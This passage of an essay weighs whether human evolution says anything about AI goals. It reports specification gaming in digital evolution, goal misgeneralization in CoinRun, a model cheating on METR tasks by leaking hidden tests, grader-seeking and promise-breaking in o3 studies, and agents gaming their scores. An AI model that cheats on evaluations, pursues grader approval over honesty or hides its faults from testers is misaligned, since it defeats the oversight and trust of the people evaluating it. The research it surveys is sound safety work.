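$$2 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates in the time that selection makes one, since there are 31,536,000 seconds in a year. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, about 126,000 updates' worth remains, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

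The figure treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. Nobody has measured the fraction that culture keeps. If it were one part in a billion, culture would be about as fast as genes by this calculation. But the conclusion that culture is much faster doesn't depend on his numbers, because people adopted the pill within one lifetime, and estimates of selection on fertility suggest that genes would need centuries to offset it.

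Pope concludes that the human jump happened because an enormous waste of learning suddenly ended. AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, because a large network keeps what it learns throughout its training run. They start again with each new model, but each one uses several times as much computing power as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing all of that earlier work would help, but it would not make progress a hundred thousand times faster.

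Pope also points to experiments in which one learning process trains another. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for producing networks that adapt quickly to new tasks, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. Pope infers that nobody has a practical reason to build a system with a billionfold imbalance like the one between brains and genes.

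He compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other car makers learn nothing about their own cars from this, because they don't use landmines.

### Disputes about the human jump

Pope's explanation depends on humans having been unusual in passing on what they learned, and some critics think he exaggerates how unusual they were. Young animals in many species imitate their parents. Beavers inherit dams, and mothers pass useful microbes to their young. In monkeys, some brain cells are active both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which may help with copying. The critics ask why other species with such ways of passing things on had not already used them to pass on a lifetime's learning, if doing so was such an easy way to gain an advantage.

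These channels carry much less than speech does. A monkey that copies an action may learn what to do without learning why it works, and inheriting a dam doesn't teach a beaver how to build one. So Pope may be right that humans became able to pass on far more. But the critics argue that the decisive event was the start of a second kind of selection, among ideas. In their account, ideas that spread from brain to brain and improved on the way led to the use of fire, specialised work and trade. If so, humans could already have had the capacity to transmit ideas, and the jump could have come from stumbling on a few good ones to start with. It would be hard to rule out a similar jump in AI by calculating how much computing power is used.

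The disagreement affects how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Call the human jump $J$, and let $G$ be the hypothesis that learning systems generally tend to jump in this way. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid J)}{P(\text{not } G \mid J)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(J \mid G)}{P(J \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone starts by giving $G$ a 20 percent chance and thinks a jump would be certain if $G$ were true. If a human jump would have had only a 5 percent chance without any general tendency, as Soares's argument suggests, then observing the jump raises the probability of $G$ to 83 percent. Pope thinks the waste of learning made a human jump almost certain anyway. If its chance without a general tendency was 95 percent, the probability of $G$ rises only to 21 percent. Someone who isn't sure what caused the human jump might put that chance at 50 percent,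 which would raise the probability of $G$ to 33 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the human case could be nearly worthless as evidence for $G$ even though the jump happened.

### AI research as a substitute for culture

Pope allows for a rapid rise in AI abilities by two other routes. AI systems could do research that improves AI, or they could seek out and refine their own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier for people to study along the way. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks both routes closely resemble what humans did. In his *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he compares an AI that works out how to train better AIs to a society that works out how to teach, and an AI that prepares data for its successor to a parent who picks a child's books. Pope answered that the resemblance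 is moderate for preparing data and low for AI research, since humans never redesigned their own brains. He also thinks we should compare the causes in detail rather than count resemblances.

Byrnes objects that Pope considers only one part of cultural progress. People generate and share ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them. Language models can take in ideas on a vast scale, as humans can, but a system that trains on its own ideas without good selection will mostly accumulate nonsense.

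Some fields have an outside check on whether an idea works. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could improve at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Proof-checking software does the same for mathematics. Business strategy and moral philosophy have no such check, so progress there depends on judging whether an idea makes sense. Mathematicians relied on that kind of judgement alone for centuries, and Byrnes adds that it improves with practice. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

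He therefore rejects the idea that we can count an AI's new experiments to measure how far it has moved beyond human knowledge. Some scientists learn much more than others from the same data. An AI with good judgement could make rapid progress from papers already published.

In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake while reasoning at length, but the correction stayed in that conversation and did not change their weights. He warned that this assessment could soon be out of date.

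A model that reasons for a long time and then loses the result is much like an animal whose learning dies with it. Pope's critics can therefore use his own mechanism to argue against him. If AI systems do a lot of research and pass the results to their successors through notes, code or training data, they may end a loss of learning like the one that human culture ended. How sudden the change would be depends on how much useful work was being lost before. Developers who already train new models on the best output of old ones have less to gain, and their models would improve more gradually.

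### Whether alignment would keep up

Pope expects alignment to mostly improve along with ability, which would make a rapid rise in ability less dangerous. In 2023 he listed eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in ability, such as better ways of setting a model's size. He did not expect any of the 88 possible pairs to interfere disastrously, though he thought tools for inspecting a network's internal workings might need rebuilding for a new design. He urged researchers to check this prediction by testing such pairs. He was more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because a model gets its values largely from its data and small changes could build up over many rounds.

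Byrnes thinks the answer depends partly on how closely people supervise the AI, and he ends up mostly pessimistic. He replaces evolution with a designer called Ev in an invented story that resembles human history. Ev is away, so he cannot correct people when they invent contraceptives. AI developers can stay and watch, and Byrnes agrees in the comments that they can hope to do better than Ev. They lose part of this advantage if they leave AI systems to do research alone for long stretches.

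He also grants the optimists that an AI with a robust wish to be obedient could apply that wish in many new situations, but he doubts whether training would have produced it. The AI might instead have come to want something that merely accompanied obedience, such as its operators' approval.

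## What tests on AI systems add to the comparison

Experimenters can check directly whether a trained system has learned to pursue its operators' approval, or something else that merely accompanied the intended goal. They can put the system in a new situation, observe what it pursues, and then train another under slightly different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with contraception available.

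When a system misbehaves in a new situation, its score on the training objective helps to separate outer failures from inner ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system with a badly written objective still scores highly, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly.

### Programs evolved to a written score

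Some of the oldest evidence comes from simulating evolution on a computer. A researcher writes a formula that scores each simulated creature or program, and the computer repeatedly copies the high scorers with small random changes. Because the researcher chooses the formula, the process is more like breeding than natural selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people whose experiments of this kind surprised them.

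In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve to walk or slither. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. Some also did a somersault. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

A corrected scoring formula can still have a loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some were tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. This time he got a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which scored nearly ten times as high. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

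GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

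These are failures of outer alignment, because the creatures and programs scored extremely well and the scoring formula was wrong. Most of them had no goals in any useful sense, so they are evidence of how easily people write down the wrong objective, not of what a mind will want.

One story in the collection is closer to the maze with red doors. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated animals to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. But they always alternated food and poison, and some networks evolved to ignore the objects and do the opposite of what they had done last time. That strategy earned high scores only while the order alternated. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the objects.

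Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. Each time a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

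Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of normal life, but the organisms still passed. Certain tasks sped up their copying, and some organisms now performed these tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by comparing organisms with their ancestors in the main environment. None of these organisms could reason about being tested, so a system can come to behave differently in a test without planning to deceive, if enough rounds of selection depend on that test.

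Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly for how surprising they were, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. But they think the most common surprise in their field is probably getting something other than what one meant to select.

### An agent that learned to run right

Langosco and colleagues produced a clear inner failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The written objective was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that always coincided with it in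 training.

An agent that ignores coins still bumps into many of them on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference is only about 8 percent of the levels in which the baseline agent missed the coin. The standard agent may have gained even that by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

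It is hard to say exactly what the agent had learned to pursue instead. It could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

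In another of their games, the agent's behavior resembles the human taste for sugar. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test reversed the ratio, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare such goals to people's concern with food and love, and suggest that a proxy is often easier to learn because it brings more frequent rewards.

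The CoinRun failure was easy to repair. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. A similar failure in a maze game was harder to repair. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where a piece of cheese had always been, and it kept using the location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

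These experiments establish the weak form of the argument for artificial systems. They offer less support for the strong form, because someone who saw the agent run right could easily have guessed what its training had been like. The agents also had no information about anything beyond their games, so they could not have inferred that they were in training or what their trainers wanted.

### Cheating by language models

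Language models have a great deal of information about how people test them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

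| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

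This behaviour could be either kind of failure. Training may have rewarded similar tricks by mistake, in which case the model is doing what its objective favoured, like the program with the empty list. Or the model may have acquired a general goal of getting good marks and applied it to METR's tasks, although the instructions called for something else. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

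Reward hacking, or getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is awarded, can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned it. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for their products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this and related work, training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, partly prevented this spread. The technique reduces the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward.

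Inoculation prompting has no counterpart in natural selection. Developers can keep the reward for a hack the same and still change what the model learns from it by changing what they tell the model. So knowing exactly which actions a training run rewarded is not enough to predict how the model will later behave. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that the remedy is incomplete, because particular triggers can still bring out unwanted behaviour.

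### Whether models pursue the grader's approval

A model that does its coding tasks well might have the goal of helping its users or of satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both goals lead to the same code as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research told the two goals apart by changing a model's beliefs about the grader.

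Højmark and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, about an invented world. In one version of this world, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other these preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each version and compared the code the two copies wrote. If each copy follows the preference its documents give the grader, the researchers call the model a reward-seeker. The documents never describe an AI obeying anyone, so the model cannot simply imitate an example.

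Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a model might not believe them, or might recognise that it was being tested. The documents also have to give two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials with only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so it adopted the style.

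To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training more than the method, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

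They then examined four stages of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style questions, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whichever party was on the other side. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

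Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
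|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers compare such rates by their odds, because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. At the late stage, the odds of breaking the promise were 6.7 (0.87/0.13) in one case and 0.1 (0.09/0.91) in the other, a factor of about 68. At the early stage, the odds differed by a factor of only about 2. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

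The late model was already breaking the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it saw the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task finished.

Deliberately training models to cheat strengthened the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python tasks, its version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Its version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents did not mention the cheats either model had learned.

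The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and both would look the same in these tests.

Even so, the o3 result differs from the evolution analogy in one respect. People who learn what natural selection favours mostly carry on as before, whereas the late o3 model learned what its grader favoured and did it. Training had given it a goal much closer to the training score than human drives are to fitness. If AI training corresponds to lifetime learning rather than to evolution, the closest human case is someone who pursues pleasure itself and gives up friends and food when a drug provides more of it.

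Such a goal can still be unsafe, even though it is close to the score. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties a reward-seeker to its developers' intentions once no grader is present, and that a flawed grader leads it to produce work that only looks correct. Varying the levels, the fix that worked in CoinRun, may also fail here. It exposed an agent whose goal was to run right, because running right stopped earning rewards, but a model that works out what the grader will reward in each new situation would keep earning them.

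Researchers may still be able to find the difference inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was evidently affecting what the model did.

### Repairs to known failures

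*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported repairs to ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking. Teams of AI agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 developed the repairs by proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and building on the results.

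The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that makes no improvement on one test therefore scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

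For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when the agents worked on only one test, the repair did not carry over to other tests. The CoinRun agent needed varied training levels for much the same reason.

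Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception and the people closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

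The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they have several sound ways to measure it, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought to measure. The agents also need watching. In another project, on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Anthropic found that its automated researchers gamed their score in unexpected ways. The essay *automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that work people cannot easily check will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the work is correct.

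### How much weight the comparison keeps

Some critics think that evidence of this kind has made the comparison with evolution obsolete. Evolution and AI training both belong to a very broad class of processes that improve something step by step. An average over such a broad class is useful mainly to people who know little about the particular case. Someone guessing how many people will die in the next war might start from the average of past wars, but once the war has begun, news of the armies and the fighting should count for far more. In 2005 nobody could observe how a capable AI system behaved in situations unlike its training, so a loose comparison may have been the best guide available. Researchers can now test this, and even mediocre evidence about actual systems may be better than a distant analogy.

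Defenders of the comparison answer that it has some predictive value. For example, bacteria that resist an antibiotic tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when there is no antibiotic, and models trained to withstand attacks generally perform somewhat worse at other things. Critics reply that people noticed such parallels only after seeing the machine learning results, but researchers have used the brain as a source of designs for neural networks before having results to explain. They argue that anyone who knows a little about how networks learn can predict what they will do without comparing them to evolution.

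Byrnes accepts evolution only as an existence proof that inner misalignment in reinforcement learning is not completely impossible. He calls this an extremely weak claim and thinks we can learn almost nothing else about AI from evolution.

A calculation shows why an existence proof settles so little. Let one hypothesis be that trained systems usually end up with goals drastically different from their training objective, and another that the differences are usually modest. Both allow for a species that likes sex and invents contraception, so suppose each gives that outcome a probability of 0.9. The observation multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by

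$$\frac{0.9}{0.9} = 1$$

and leaves them where they were, however striking the example is.

Contraception counts against a third hypothesis, that an optimising process always gives its product the goal it optimises for. Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, and thinks contraception would have only a 5 percent chance of arising if that hypothesis were true.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of contraception | After |
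|---|---|---|---|
| The goals always match | 20% | 0.05 | 1% |
| They usually differ modestly | 50% | 0.9 | 62% |
| They usually differ drastically | 30% | 0.9 | 37% |

Drastic differences have become more likely, but only because the first hypothesis has nearly been ruled out. The odds between the other two are still five to three. Anyone who argues that the human case favours the strong form has to explain why contraception would have been less likely if differences were usually modest. CoinRun is also evidence against the first hypothesis, and it comes from an actual neural network, so the human example now adds little even there. But the CoinRun agent is not a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky gives the human case great weight because natural selection did produce one.

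Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the direct evidence points the other way. They were defending their company, Mechanize, against people who say its work endangers the world. They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares have listed cases of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all rare, and are human vices rather than signs of alien goals.

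That is a fair objection to the claim that AI goals will be alien, but a weaker one to the claim that they will differ from what developers wanted, since no developer wanted a model that would blackmail people. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published seven months later, also makes cheating look less rare, at least on difficult tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence about a language model's goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that this reasoning could cast doubt on anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to believe that without specific evidence. The example leaves out the training that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody has spent months rewarding the co-worker for seeming generous.

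Their main defence is that the tests come too early, like a king testing a general's loyalty by giving him only one battalion. They argue that ideas that worked on a weak AI have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone, and no experiment on a current model puts it in a position to do that.

The calculation about contraception also applies to reassuring test results, which become weaker evidence of good goals as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having good goals before a test, and a model with good goals passes 95 percent of the time. If a model with bad goals cannot recognise the test and passes only 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals to 76 percent. If it can recognise the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 51 percent.

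METR similarly takes some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating, because the cheating suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it knew it was being tested. The model may have noticed tests less often, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

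Barnett and colleagues can fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory if visible faults and a lack of visible faults are both grounds for worry. METR answers that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether models were really improving. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between an AI too weak to be dangerous and one too strong to stop. They compare the stages in between to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend some time in those stages, where people could still notice and correct problems.

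That time would be useful only if the faults show. Human evolution offers little guidance on this, because people never had to hide their motives from natural selection. Ofria's digital organisms are a closer precedent, and he found out about them only because their copying rates had started to rise when they should have stayed level.
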